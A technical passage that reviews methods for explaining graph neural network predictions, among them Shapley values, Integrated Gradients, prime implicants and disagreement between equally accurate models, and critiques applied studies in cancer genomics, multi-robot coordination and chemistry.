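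Shares also have a drawback, because each one shrinks as redundant evidence accumulates. In an example from *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), one strong input raises a probability from 0.5 to almost 1 and gets a score of 0.5. Adding a second, equally strong input hardly changes the probability, but now each input gets only 0.25. If we explain the logit instead, the first input scores 100 with or without the second. Two edges can therefore be redundant for the probability but not for the logit.

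This dilution can reverse a ranking. Suppose any one of ten interchangeable edges is enough to add 1 to the output, and an eleventh edge independently adds 0.2. Each of the ten has a Shapley value of 0.1 and the eleventh has 0.2, so the eleventh ranks first, even though removing all ten would lower the output five times as much as removing the eleventh.

Real data can have this structure too. Huang, Shirani and Luo (2024), in *Factorized Explainer for Graph Neural Networks*, describe MUTAG as a task in which either an NO₂ or an NH₂ group is enough for a positive label. They consider it natural for an explainer to return one of the groups present. They argue that explainers such as PGExplainer can't be optimal on such tasks, because they score each part of a graph from its surroundings alone. If a molecule has an NO₂ group at one end and an NH₂ group at the other, such an explainer can't use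 the presence of one as a reason to leave out the other. But returning one group is a convention, and a chemist who wants to make the molecule safe needs to know about both.

### When two edges matter only together

In the opposite case, the output is $f = ab$, as in the chain of papers where information had to cross both citations. The table compares the two models, again with both weights at 1.

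| Method | Either edge is enough, $\min(1, a+b)$ | Both edges are needed, $ab$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Occlusion | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Shapley value | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Mask learner with a small size penalty | Keeps one edge | Keeps both edges |
| Smallest deletion that changes the output | Both edges | Either edge |

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value give each edge a score of ½ in both of these models, although deleting one edge does nothing in the first and reduces the output to zero in the second. More computation wouldn't change the scores. Both models output 1 with both edges and 0 with neither, so any method that treats interchangeable edges alike and whose scores add up to the difference in output must give each edge ½.

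The two methods don't always agree, either. Suppose the output is the smaller of two edge weights, 3 and 2. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the edge with weight 2, because only that weight limits the output along the method's path. The Shapley value splits the credit equally, giving each edge 1. Shrikumar and colleagues found that one of their scoring rules also gave everything to the smaller input, and they objected that this hides that both inputs matter.

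What separates the two models in the table is the interaction between the edges:

$$I = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

The interaction between the two edges is −1 when either edge is enough and +1 when both are needed. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, interpret a negative value as redundancy and a positive one as synergy. The Shapley value of each edge is 1/2 in both cases because it combines the edge's individual contribution with half of the interaction. This gives 1 − 1/2 when either edge is enough and 0 + 1/2 when both are needed.

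*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) makes the same point about the connections between a model's internal components: one score per edge doesn't show whether the effect of changing one edge depends on another. It compares the joint effect of changing two edges with the sum of their separate effects. (If we measure effects by deleting edges, the signs reverse, because deleting two redundant edges does more than the sum of the separate deletions.)

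Giving each edge a single score loses no information when the edges don't interact. In the linear GNNs that He and colleagues analysed, edges in the same layer don't interact, but edges in different layers can, as the two citations in the chain do.

### Finding groups that act together

Muschalik and colleagues developed GraphSHAP-IQ to measure interactions in trained GNNs. It gives every group of nodes a score for what the group contributes beyond all its smaller subgroups. A molecule with 30 atoms has about a billion groups. If the pooling and output layers are linear, most of these groups score zero, because a group can have a nonzero score only if all its members lie within reach of a single node. For one mutagenic molecule of this size, the method needed 7,693 runs of the model instead of about a billion.

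In that molecule, the interactions within the NO₂ groups contributed more than the nitrogen atoms did alone. In one example from a GNN trained to detect benzene, the interaction among all six ring atoms had the largest positive score. These results are fairly direct evidence that trained GNNs use synergy, though they come from individual molecules. Muschalik and colleagues also found that a nonlinear output network creates interactions between atoms that are out of each other's reach, which their shortcut would miss. Their method scores nodes, and they mention removing edges only as an alternative.

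Chen, Xia and colleagues (July 2026) argue in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls* that explainers that perturb one edge at a time undervalue groups such as NO₂, whose two nitrogen–oxygen bonds matter more together than separately. Their method, SeeExplainer, divides a graph into clusters around its best-connected nodes. It splits a cluster further if the two halves' ratios of edges to nodes add up to more than the whole cluster's ratio. It then deletes each cluster and each edge between clusters, and keeps those whose deletion lowers the output more than deleting a single edge does on average.

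SeeExplainer had a higher Fid+ minus Fid− than six other explainers in all 20 combinations of ten datasets and two types of GNN. For a GIN on MUTAG, it scored 64.2 and the next best method scored 41.3, with both scores multiplied by 100.

These results don't show that synergy is the reason. The clusters depend only on how the graph is connected, so a cluster needn't match any group the model treats as a unit. The threshold doesn't test for synergy either, because a cluster of four bonds that each add 0.1 independently will easily exceed the average for one bond. SeeExplainer's score was nearly the same at every sparsity level, which suggests it returned the same subgraph each time while the other explainers had to meet each size limit.

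Chen and colleagues also report that in 11 of the 20 combinations, explanations containing both clusters and connecting edges scored higher than the sum of the scores for clusters alone and connecting edges alone. This is weak evidence of synergy, because parts that contribute independently can produce the same result. The score, Fid+ minus Fid−, equals the output on the explanation minus the output on the rest of the graph. Suppose two parts each add 0.4 to the output, independently, and nothing else matters. Together they score 0.8 − 0 = 0.8, while each part alone scores 0.4 − 0.4 = 0. Computing the interaction $I$ for the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds would be a much better test.

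### The smallest subgraph and the guaranteed one

If we drop the scores and ask only for a set of edges, there are still at least two reasonable definitions of the right one. Azzolin and colleagues compare them in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*. A trivial explanation is a smallest subgraph that gets the same label as the full graph. A prime implicant is a subgraph $R$ that guarantees the label:

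$$\hat y(R') = \hat y(G)\quad\text{for every } R' \text{ with } R\subseteq R'\subseteq G$$

where $\hat y$ is the predicted label, and no smaller part of $R$ gives the same guarantee. A trivial explanation has to work only in isolation, while a prime implicant has to keep working whichever other parts of the graph we add back.

Suppose two classifiers each receive a triangle of three nodes. One outputs "yes" if a graph has at least one edge, and the other outputs "yes" if it has no isolated nodes. Any single edge with its two end nodes is a trivial explanation for both classifiers. It is also a prime implicant for the first, but not for the second, because adding back the third node without its edges creates an isolated node and changes the answer to "no". A prime implicant for the second classifier needs two edges, so that every node has an edge.

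Azzolin and colleagues prove that these two classifiers have the same trivial explanations on every graph where they give the same answer. Someone who saw only trivial explanations could not tell which of the two rules a model uses, while prime implicants can show the difference.

If the classifier tests whether a graph contains a particular structure, such as a house or an NO₂ group, and the graph does contain it, every trivial explanation is also a prime implicant. This is reassuring for the many benchmarks with planted motifs. But a prime implicant isn't always a trivial explanation. Suppose either an NO₂ group or a carbon ring is enough for a label, and a molecule has both. Both are prime implicants, but only the NO₂ group is a trivial explanation, because it has fewer bonds. An explainer that searches for the smallest sufficient subgraph would not report the ring.

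Azzolin and colleagues also show that several self-explaining designs, including GSAT, minimize their training loss exactly when they return trivial explanations. The proof assumes a classifier that labels every graph correctly, including fragments. This assumption excludes the violet-node model, whose classifier labels a lone violet node "positive" even though there are no blue nodes. Azzolin and colleagues expect the analysis to extend to many post-hoc explainers, since these also look for a smallest subgraph.

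Neither definition guarantees a unique answer. When either of two edges is enough, each edge is a prime implicant, and the definition gives no basis for choosing between them. The complete list of prime implicants is unique, so in this sense there is one right answer, but it is a list of sets rather than a single set. This list distinguishes the two models in the table above. It contains two one-edge sets when either edge is enough, and one two-edge set when both are needed.

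The list of prime implicants can be too long to use, however. If a model requires at least 10 of 20 interchangeable edges, there are 184,756 prime implicants. Each one can also be large: under the rule "no isolated nodes", a prime implicant for a graph of 100 nodes contains at least 50 edges. Checking a single candidate can require running the model on a very large number of subgraphs.

A correct prime implicant can get a low faithfulness score. Azzolin and colleagues prove that an explanation has perfect sufficiency if and only if it contains a prime implicant, but has some necessity only if it overlaps with every prime implicant. When either of two edges is enough for the prediction, one edge alone is a correct prime implicant, but its necessity is zero. Its faithfulness score is therefore also zero, because the score is the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity.

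### What the impossibility theorem rules out

The main theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) covers only methods that are complete and linear, so it doesn't prove that attribution in general can't work, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a common way of computing Shapley values, have both properties.

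The theorem concerns someone who sees only the scores and has to decide how the output changes as one feature varies near its current value. For example, the output might rise or fall. Whatever rule this person uses, there are models for which

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

where the two terms are the worst-case chances of being right under each possibility. Flipping a coin achieves equality, so the scores guarantee nothing better than guessing.

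For example, suppose a model has only one feature, with a value of 1, a baseline of 0 and a score of 0.5. Completeness requires only that the output at 1 exceed the output at 0 by 0.5. One model's output might rise steadily from 0 to 0.5, while another's rises from 0 to 0.7 and then falls through 0.5 as the feature reaches 1. The feature gets the same score in both models, but increasing it slightly raises the first output and lowers the second.

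The theorem assumes that the feature can vary over an interval around its current value, with some of the baseline outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the class of possible models includes functions like the second one. Bilodeau and colleagues note that the proof would also work for discrete features with more than a few values.

The theorem doesn't rule out gradients for very small changes, where Bilodeau and colleagues prove they can be perfectly reliable. It also doesn't rule out changing the feature and rerunning the model, which the same paper recommends. Because the theorem is a worst-case result, trained models could behave better. In the paper's experiments, though, SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing on real tabular and image data. Gradients and LIME did better on simple tabular data but not on images.

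The theorem doesn't carry over directly to ordinary edges, because an edge is either present or absent, and two values don't form an interval. The assumption about rich models would also need checking, since a GNN applies the same weights to every edge and can't learn a separate function for each. The theorem is more relevant to continuous edge features, such as payment amount, if someone wants to know whether a larger payment would raise a fraud score.

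A similar limit does hold for present-or-absent edges, and it can be proved with the two models in the table. An edge that scores ½ under Integrated Gradients or the Shapley value can have a deletion effect of either 0 or 1, so nobody can infer from that score alone what deleting the edge would do.

### Equally accurate models with different explanations

The ambiguity so far has been about what "the explanation" of a fixed model means. A separate ambiguity arises when several models predict equally well but work differently. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect.

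Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when equally good models order two features differently. A faithful ranking matches each model's attributions, a stable ranking is the same for every model, and a complete ranking puts every pair of features in order. Suppose one model gives feature A a higher attribution than B, and an equally good model does the opposite. A complete ranking has to put one first, say A. If the ranking is also stable, it puts A first for the second model too, which contradicts that model's attributions. The researchers checked this short proof in the proof assistant Lean.

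The argument doesn't rely on anything specific to features, so it also applies to edges. If one GNN recognizes a house by its roof and another by its square, no single ranking of the six edges can be faithful to both. Caraker and colleagues propose averaging attributions over many models, which ranks interchangeable features equally. As with ensembles of self-explaining GNNs, the average may not describe any individual model. The conflict doesn't arise when there is only one model to explain, because a ranking can be both faithful to that model and complete. The theorem also takes the attributions as given, so it doesn't help in choosing between explainers.

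In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on real driving scenes. Each scene was a graph of road users and other objects, whose edges recorded how their distances, movements and relative positions changed over five video frames. The models predicted what the car would do, such as going straight slowly or steering left. Spieker and colleagues trained 116 GNNs and kept the 32 that performed within 5% of the best. They also trained 100 boosted-tree models that looked at one pair of objects at a time, all of which met the same standard.

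They then used SHAP to rank about 40 features of the relations between objects, and measured how closely the rankings agreed using Kendall's W, which is 1 if all models produce the same ranking and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

| Models | All predictions | Correct predictions only |
|---|---|---|
| 32 GNNs | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 100 pair-based models | 0.32 | 0.40 |

The GNNs hardly agreed. Their W was 0.07, while 32 random rankings would average 1/32, or about 0.03. A W of 0.07 corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.04 between two GNNs, compared with 0.31 between two pair-based models.

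The higher W for correct predictions may be partly an artefact. If the calculation includes only the models that were right about a scene, it compares fewer rankings, which tends to raise W even when the rankings are random. W averages 0.2 for five random rankings and is always 1 for a single ranking, which could explain why the GNNs' values for correct predictions ranged up to 1.00.

Spieker and colleagues found it reassuring that the models agreed fairly well on the few most influential features, with a kappa of 0.6 to 0.9. Kappa measures agreement and should be 0 when agreement is no better than chance. But they describe calculating chance agreement from a uniform distribution, which makes it 50% when the categories are "important" and "not important". Under that formula, GNNs that each picked one of the 45 features at random would get a kappa of 0.91, and GNNs that picked five at random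 would get about 0.6, so the reported values are weak evidence of agreement.

The study is also limited because it used one GNN architecture and ranked features of relations rather than edges. Exact SHAP values are practical to compute for trees but usually not for neural networks, so approximation error may explain some of the gap between the two kinds of model.

Spieker and colleagues suggest two causes. The data may contain several equally good clues, such as a pedestrian on the crossing and a ball rolling into the street, and different models may learn different ones. Or the networks may be so large that they can represent the same predictions in many ways. The researchers couldn't separate these causes with their data.

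They conclude that people should stop asking why a particular model made a prediction and ask what a good model could base that prediction on. That suits someone who wants to learn about traffic, but an investigator after a crash needs to know what the model in that car used. Studying the other 31 GNNs can't establish this, and their disagreement doesn't show that the question has no answer. If the model in the car would have braked for either the pedestrian or the ball, the accurate answer is that either was enough, and a ranking can't express that.

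## How people choose a method in applied work

Biologists, robotics researchers and chemists use explainers to find out what a model used, to learn about the world, or sometimes both. They usually have no known correct explanation to compare against, so they judge explainers by other evidence, such as known cancer genes or laboratory measurements. That evidence often suits only one of the two purposes.

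### Breast cancer genes in a protein network

*Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, from May 2026, compares saliency, Integrated Gradients, GNNExplainer and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The researchers took gene-activity measurements from 1,109 breast tumour samples and 113 normal tissue samples. They assigned each gene's value to its protein in a network of 100,000 protein interactions, then trained a three-layer GNN to tell tumour from normal tissue. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two classes, was 89.7%. All four explainers scored proteins, not the interactions between them.

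As a control, the researchers first ran the explainers on artificial graphs of 8 to 12 nodes, where they knew which nodes determined the label. The table shows what share of its attribution each explainer gave to those nodes.

| Nodes that determine the label | Saliency | Integrated Gradients | GNNExplainer | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One node | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.65 |
| A hub and its neighbours | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
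| A connected group of five | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| A chain of five | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.77 |

On the last two tasks, saliency and GNNExplainer did little better than the 0.42 an explainer would get by giving all 12 nodes the same score. Saliency was the best at finding a single node. It ranked that node first in every test graph, while Integrated Gradients and LRP did so in 70% of them.

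However, this control favours Integrated Gradients and LRP, because both multiply by a node's input and the researchers gave the relevant nodes unusually large inputs. In the hub task, the hub's neighbours had inputs near 2 or −2, while most background nodes had inputs between −0.6 and 0.6. Someone could therefore find the neighbours without a model by picking the nodes with inputs furthest from zero.

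For the real network, the outside evidence was four genes with a known role in breast cancer: TP53, BRCA1, ESR1 and MYC. The researchers checked whether each explainer scored these genes and their direct neighbours higher than the rest of the network. The enrichment ratio is the average score inside this group divided by the average outside it.

| Explainer | Enrichment ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
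| Integrated Gradients | 4.4–11.2 | 0.26–0.29 |
| Saliency | 2.0–2.8 | 0.56–0.60 |
| LRP | 0.6–2.9 | 0.37–0.39 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.1–0.3 | 0.35–0.36 |

The researchers describe this as a trade-off between finding local neighbourhoods and ranking the whole network. But an AUROC of 0.26 is much worse than guessing, so Integrated Gradients' high averages must come from a few genes with very large scores.

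Integrated Gradients also gave all four cancer genes a score of 0, and its scores peaked among their immediate neighbours. The researchers call this an "eye-of-the-storm" pattern and suggest using it to find other disease genes. But the zeros could come from how the data were prepared. Saliency gave TP53 and ESR1 high scores, so the model was sensitive to them. Integrated Gradients would still return 0 if the input values for these genes were missing or zero, because it multiplies by the input.

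The researchers turned the pattern into a hub score, the average attribution one and two steps from a protein divided by the average farther away. They then combined the explainers' rankings, much as RankFusion does in malware detection, and tuned the weights in a second version. The table gives each gene's rank among about 11,000 proteins.

| Gene | Integrated Gradients | Combined | Combined and tuned |
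|---|---|---|---|
| TP53 | 79 | 5 | 5 |
| BRCA1 | 900 | 149 | 72 |
| ESR1 | 20 | 70 | 70 |
| MYC | 27 | 151 | 54 |

Combining the rankings improved the ranks of two genes and worsened those of the other two. The researchers had designed the score after looking at these same four genes, so the ranks don't show how well it would find other genes. A fair test would set aside some known cancer genes until the score was final.

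Another concern is that the hub score tends to rise with a protein's number of interactions, which exceeds 2,000 for both TP53 and MYC. The rank correlation between the score and that number was 0.72 for Integrated Gradients and 0.79 for the tuned combination. The researchers argue that combining methods reduces this dependence, because a linear fit on the logarithm of the number of interactions explained only 2% of the variation in the combined scores, compared with 20% for Integrated Gradients. But people would pick candidates by rank, and the tuned combination's ranking follows the number of interactions more closely. A list sorted by that number alone would be a useful baseline.

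Finally, the researchers looked up the biological roles of each method's top 100 genes. Integrated Gradients favoured protein production, saliency favoured nerve signalling, and LRP favoured the breakdown of drugs and other chemicals. The combined rankings favoured known cancer pathways, a result the researchers considered more plausible.

The researchers wanted to learn about the disease, but the model's task was only to separate tumour from normal tissue. Growing tumours need a lot of protein, so the model may well have used genes for protein production. In that case, Integrated Gradients described the model correctly and was scored lower for it. Comparing explanations with known cancer genes can't show which explainer was faithful, and finding four of those genes doesn't confirm any new candidate. The researchers treat the new hubs as hypotheses and call for independent biological validation.

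### Messages between robots

Robotics researchers more often want to know what the model used. *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kailas, Jain and Ravichandar, 2025) studies simulated teams of three to five robots that have to reach assigned positions, pass through a narrow gap or find a landmark. Each robot is a node, and a one-layer GATv2 passes messages between all of them before each robot chooses an action. An explainer should show which messages influenced the robots' actions, which could help engineers debug the robots.

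Kailas and colleagues compared GNNExplainer, GraphMask and Attention Explainer, which returns the attention weights. They measured Fid+, Fid− and the difference between them, using absolute changes in the model's output. They also measured unfaithfulness, which is 0 when the explanation alone gives the same distribution over actions as the full graph and approaches 1 as the two distributions diverge. They averaged these scores over the time steps of 50 episodes per setting.

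GNNExplainer generally had the largest difference between Fid+ and Fid−, followed by Attention Explainer and then GraphMask. Attention Explainer did slightly better than GNNExplainer on unfaithfulness in five of the nine combinations of task and team size, and slightly worse in the other four.

The researchers then changed the training to make each robot concentrate on fewer messages. They added the entropy of the attention weights $\alpha$ to the usual loss:

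$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} = \mathcal{L} + \lambda H(\alpha), \qquad H(\alpha) = -\sum_i \alpha_i\log\alpha_i$$

Entropy is highest when a robot spreads its attention evenly and zero when it attends to a single robot. With this change, Attention Explainer became the best method on both measures. GraphMask became more faithful but didn't improve on the difference between Fid+ and Fid−, and GNNExplainer's results were mixed.

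Part of Attention Explainer's gain may come from how the test uses its weights. Suppose a robot attends equally to three robots, including itself. When the test uses the attention weights as a mask, it cuts each message to a third of its strength, so the output can change a lot even if the weights describe the messages' importance perfectly. If the robot attends to only one robot, the mask leaves that robot's message at full strength and the output stays the same.

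The theoretical argument for the change also has a gap, because lower entropy does not always widen the distance between the explanation and the rest of the graph, although Kailas and colleagues say it does. They measure this distance for each robot as $\sum_i|2\alpha_i-1|$. Moving from weights of ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ to ½, ½, 0 lowers the entropy from 1.10 to 0.69 but leaves the distance at 1, since it grows only once one weight exceeds ½.

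The reported finding of little or no loss in performance holds in most settings. In the narrow-gap task with four robots, the share of robots that reached their goals rose from 69% to 100%, but the average reward fell from 44.5 to 32.1, and the share of episodes without collisions between robots fell from 58% to 32%. The results varied a lot between episodes, so an engineer would need to check this trade-off for their own task.

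Fidelity scores are the right kind of evidence here because the question is about the model. But the explanations after retraining describe new policies, so they can't explain what an older one did. For teams this small, an engineer may not need an explainer. In a team of five, each robot receives messages from four others, so 16 runs of the model cover every combination of messages that robot could lose at one time step. To find out whether a lost message would have caused a collision, the engineer would also have to simulate the rest of the episode.

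### Molecules that differ in one place

Chemists can compare explanations with experiments using matched molecular pairs, which are pairs of molecules that differ in only one small part. If a laboratory has measured a property of both molecules, the difference shows how swapping that part changed the property. Janssen, Wollschläger and colleagues (2026), in *When machine learning models learn chemistry I*, use this idea in a test called WISP. They score each atom by replacing it with up to 12 other elements and averaging the change in the model's prediction. For each pair, they add up the scores in the swapped part of each molecule and compare the difference between the two sums with the change in the prediction. They also compare the scores of the whole molecules with the measured change in the property.

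The table gives the squared correlation, $r^2$, for GNNs on molecules that they had not seen in training.

| Property | Swapped part and predicted change | Whole molecule and actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated lipophilicity | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Measured lipophilicity | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Solubility | 0.96 | 0.77 |

Lipophilicity is how readily a compound dissolves in fat rather than water. Calculated lipophilicity is the sum of fixed contributions from each type of atom, so the correct scores are known. Even these scores reach an $r^2$ of only 0.93 on the swapped part, because swapping one group can change the contributions of the atoms next to it. An explainer can therefore score below 1 on this test without making a mistake. The solubility result comes from only 44 pairs.

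The first column shows whether the scores track the model, and the second whether they track chemistry. Janssen, Wollschläger and colleagues (2026), in *When machine learning models learn chemistry II*, found a much larger gap between training and test molecules for two random forests, which are not GNNs. For the forest that predicted how strongly compounds block Factor Xa, a protein involved in blood clotting, the $r^2$ with the actual change was 0.92 on training molecules and 0.08 on new ones. For the forest that predicted mutagenicity, it was 0.86 on training molecules and 0.09 on new ones.

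The Factor Xa model predicted the strengths of new molecules fairly well, with an $r^2$ of 0.63, but predicting the difference between two similar molecules is harder. Suppose two compounds have measured strengths of 6.6 and 6.1, and the model predicts 6.3 and 6.4. Each prediction is off by only 0.3, but the model predicts an increase from the first compound to the second when the measured strength decreases. An explanation faithful to the model's predicted change would be chemically wrong too. A test on matched pairs should also report how well the model predicts the change, so that readers can separate the model's errors from the explainer's.

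In *MolLedger*, Ji (2026) reports both kinds of error for models of how the body absorbs and processes drugs. MolLedger is a GNN whose atom scores add up to the prediction. It is also trained to make those scores correlate with known atomic properties, such as lipophilicity. On most tasks, it assigned less of the predicted change to the unchanged part of the molecule than post-hoc methods on an ordinary GNN did, and most of its remaining error came from its predictions.

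In one pair of compounds, chemists would expect replacing a fatty ring with a small polar group to increase solubility. On the same ordinary GNN, Grad-CAM gave negative scores to atoms in both groups, while Integrated Gradients gave positive scores to atoms in both. The WISP method gave the ring negative scores and the polar group positive ones, as chemists would expect. Ji concludes that post-hoc methods are unreliable for understanding what drives a prediction. The example doesn't support a conclusion that broad, because positive scores of 0.2 for the ring and 0.9 for its replacement would correctly account for a predicted increase of 0.7.

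MolLedger's own scores also call for caution. Ji proves that the design can represent any prediction rule while dividing the total among the atoms in any positive proportions. If two atoms' scores must add up to 2, the model could assign them 1 and 1 or 1.5 and 0.5 without changing its prediction. The extra training term favors divisions that match chemistry better, so agreement with chemistry is partly built in and is weak evidence about what the model used.

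### Drugs in solved protein structures

In *Explainability Methods from Machine Learning Detect Important Drugs' Atoms in Drug-Target Interactions*, Mahindran, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained GINs to predict how strongly drugs bind to proteins, then applied four gradient-based explainers to the drugs' atoms. For each drug, they took the top half of the atoms from each explainer and divided the number of atoms on all four lists by the number on at least one. The average was 0.15 for kinases and 0.16 for G-protein-coupled receptors, two families of proteins. Four random halves would give about 0.07, so the explainers agreed more than they would by chance, but only modestly.

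They then checked whether the atoms on all four lists touch the protein in experimentally solved structures. In 759 kinase structures, 76% of the drug atoms within 2 Å (two ten-billionths of a metre) of the binding pocket were on all four lists, but within 4 Å, the usual limit for direct contact, the share was only 13%. An overlap of 0.15 means these atoms make up at most 15% of an average drug, so 13% may be no higher than their share of the drug as a whole.

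The selected atoms also tended to lie at the edge of the drug, where atoms are more likely to touch the protein. Comparing the explainers with a simple ranking of atoms by distance from the drug's centre would test whether they add anything. Even if the selected atoms perfectly matched those that touch the protein, that wouldn't show that the model relied on them or that they make the drug bind more strongly.

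### When a faithful explanation misleads a scientist

Suppose the active compounds in a dataset were more often stored as salts, so their records more often include a chloride ion. A model can then learn to predict "active" from the chloride alone. *Model agnostic generation of counterfactual explanations for molecules* mentions this kind of imbalance as a known source of shortcuts. A faithful explainer marks the chloride, and deleting it lowers the prediction, so the explanation passes the deletion test. But a chemist who takes the explanation to mean that chloride causes the activity might add it to other compounds and find that it has no effect.

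The same explanation would help an engineer checking the model, because it reveals the shortcut. *GRAFT* (Sahoo and Mishra, 2026) tested this use by adding an artificial feature to the nodes of several graphs and retraining the GNNs. The feature was present in 95% of the nodes in one class and 5% of the others. The paper's method, which averages the size of Integrated Gradients scores over ten varied nodes per class, ranked the artificial feature among the top three in all 11 tests and first in nine. These results are a good account of the models but would be a false account of the classes, because the researchers had made the feature up.

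To test a suspected cause, a scientist needs evidence that doesn't depend on the model, such as a new experiment that changes only that cause. Better deletion tests can't provide this evidence, because they only measure the model.

### A worked choice for one molecule

Suppose a GCN gives a molecule a 0.90 probability of being mutagenic, which is a margin of 2.2. The molecule has 20 bonds, an NO₂ group and a carbon ring. A chemist wants to know which bonds the GCN relied on. The steps below combine results from separate studies, so the procedure as a whole is an untested inference.

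| Step | Choice for this molecule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| State the question | Which bonds made this GCN prefer "mutagenic"? | Published: explainers with different definitions can rank the same edges differently |
| Fix the intervention | Delete bonds and recompute all weights; also replace the NO₂ group with hydrogen | Published: results depend on how one removes edges. The hydrogen check is an inference from work on matched pairs |
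| Fix the output | The margin between the classes | Published: a logit can change without any change in the probabilities. Making the margin the default is an inference |
| Fix the unit | Both arcs of a bond together, then whole groups | Published: joining arcs can change which ranking does best |
| Compare with random edges | Other connected sets of the same size | Published: random edges sometimes match explainers. Requiring connected sets is an inference |
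| Use a known rule | Train the same kind of GCN to detect NO₂ groups | Published: such tests can expose bad explainers. Applying the result to the original GCN is an inference |
| Repeat the runs | Five restarts of any method with a random step | Published: GNNExplainer's rankings can change between restarts. Five is a judgement |
| Report conflicts | Give each result with its intervention | Published advice on reporting. Leaving a conflict unresolved is a judgement |

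A chemist who wants to know which bonds support one class over another should use an explainer that returns signed scores. *Explainable artificial intelligence reveals divergent learning* notes that EdgeSHAPer, which estimates a Shapley value for each edge by random sampling, can separate positive from negative contributions, unlike GNNExplainer. Integrated Gradients is another candidate. GNNExplainer would suit a chemist who wanted a small set of bonds that preserves the prediction.

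The comparison should include whole groups of atoms because scores for single atoms can be hard to use. *Chemically Interpretable Explanations for Molecular Property Prediction via Fragment-Level Shapley Values* reports that atom scores can vary widely within one functional group. The right unit depends on what the user can act on. For malware detection, *Transparent Malware Detection With Granular Assembly Flow Explainability via Graph Neural Networks* (Higgins, Razavi-Far and colleagues, 2026) instead splits blocks of code into single instructions, because a highlighted block doesn't show which instruction mattered.

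For the known-rule test, the chemist should first replace the NO₂ group in some test molecules to confirm that the new GCN uses it. If an explainer then ranks the group's bonds near the bottom, it is a poor candidate. Passing the test is weaker evidence for an explainer than failing is against it, because the original GCN may use a more complicated rule.

Suppose both explainers pass but disagree about the original molecule. Integrated Gradients ranks the three bonds of the NO₂ group highest, counting the one that attaches it, while EdgeSHAPer ranks three ring bonds highest in all five runs. There are only 1,140 sets of three bonds, so the chemist can test every connected set instead of drawing some at random. Deleting the NO₂ bonds lowers the margin from 2.2 to −0.3, a larger drop than 98% of the connected sets produce. Deleting the three ring bonds lowers it to 1.1, which is about an average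 drop for a connected set. Integrated Gradients therefore seems to give the better explanation of this prediction.

But when the chemist replaces the whole NO₂ group with hydrogen, which gives an ordinary molecule, the margin falls only to 1.8. If the GCN had relied heavily on the group, we would expect a much larger drop. The strange fragments left by deleting the bonds may have caused much of that deletion's effect. The chemist should report both numbers and say that the GCN's reliance on the NO₂ group remains uncertain. To learn whether the group makes the real compound mutagenic, someone would have to test both molecules on bacteria.
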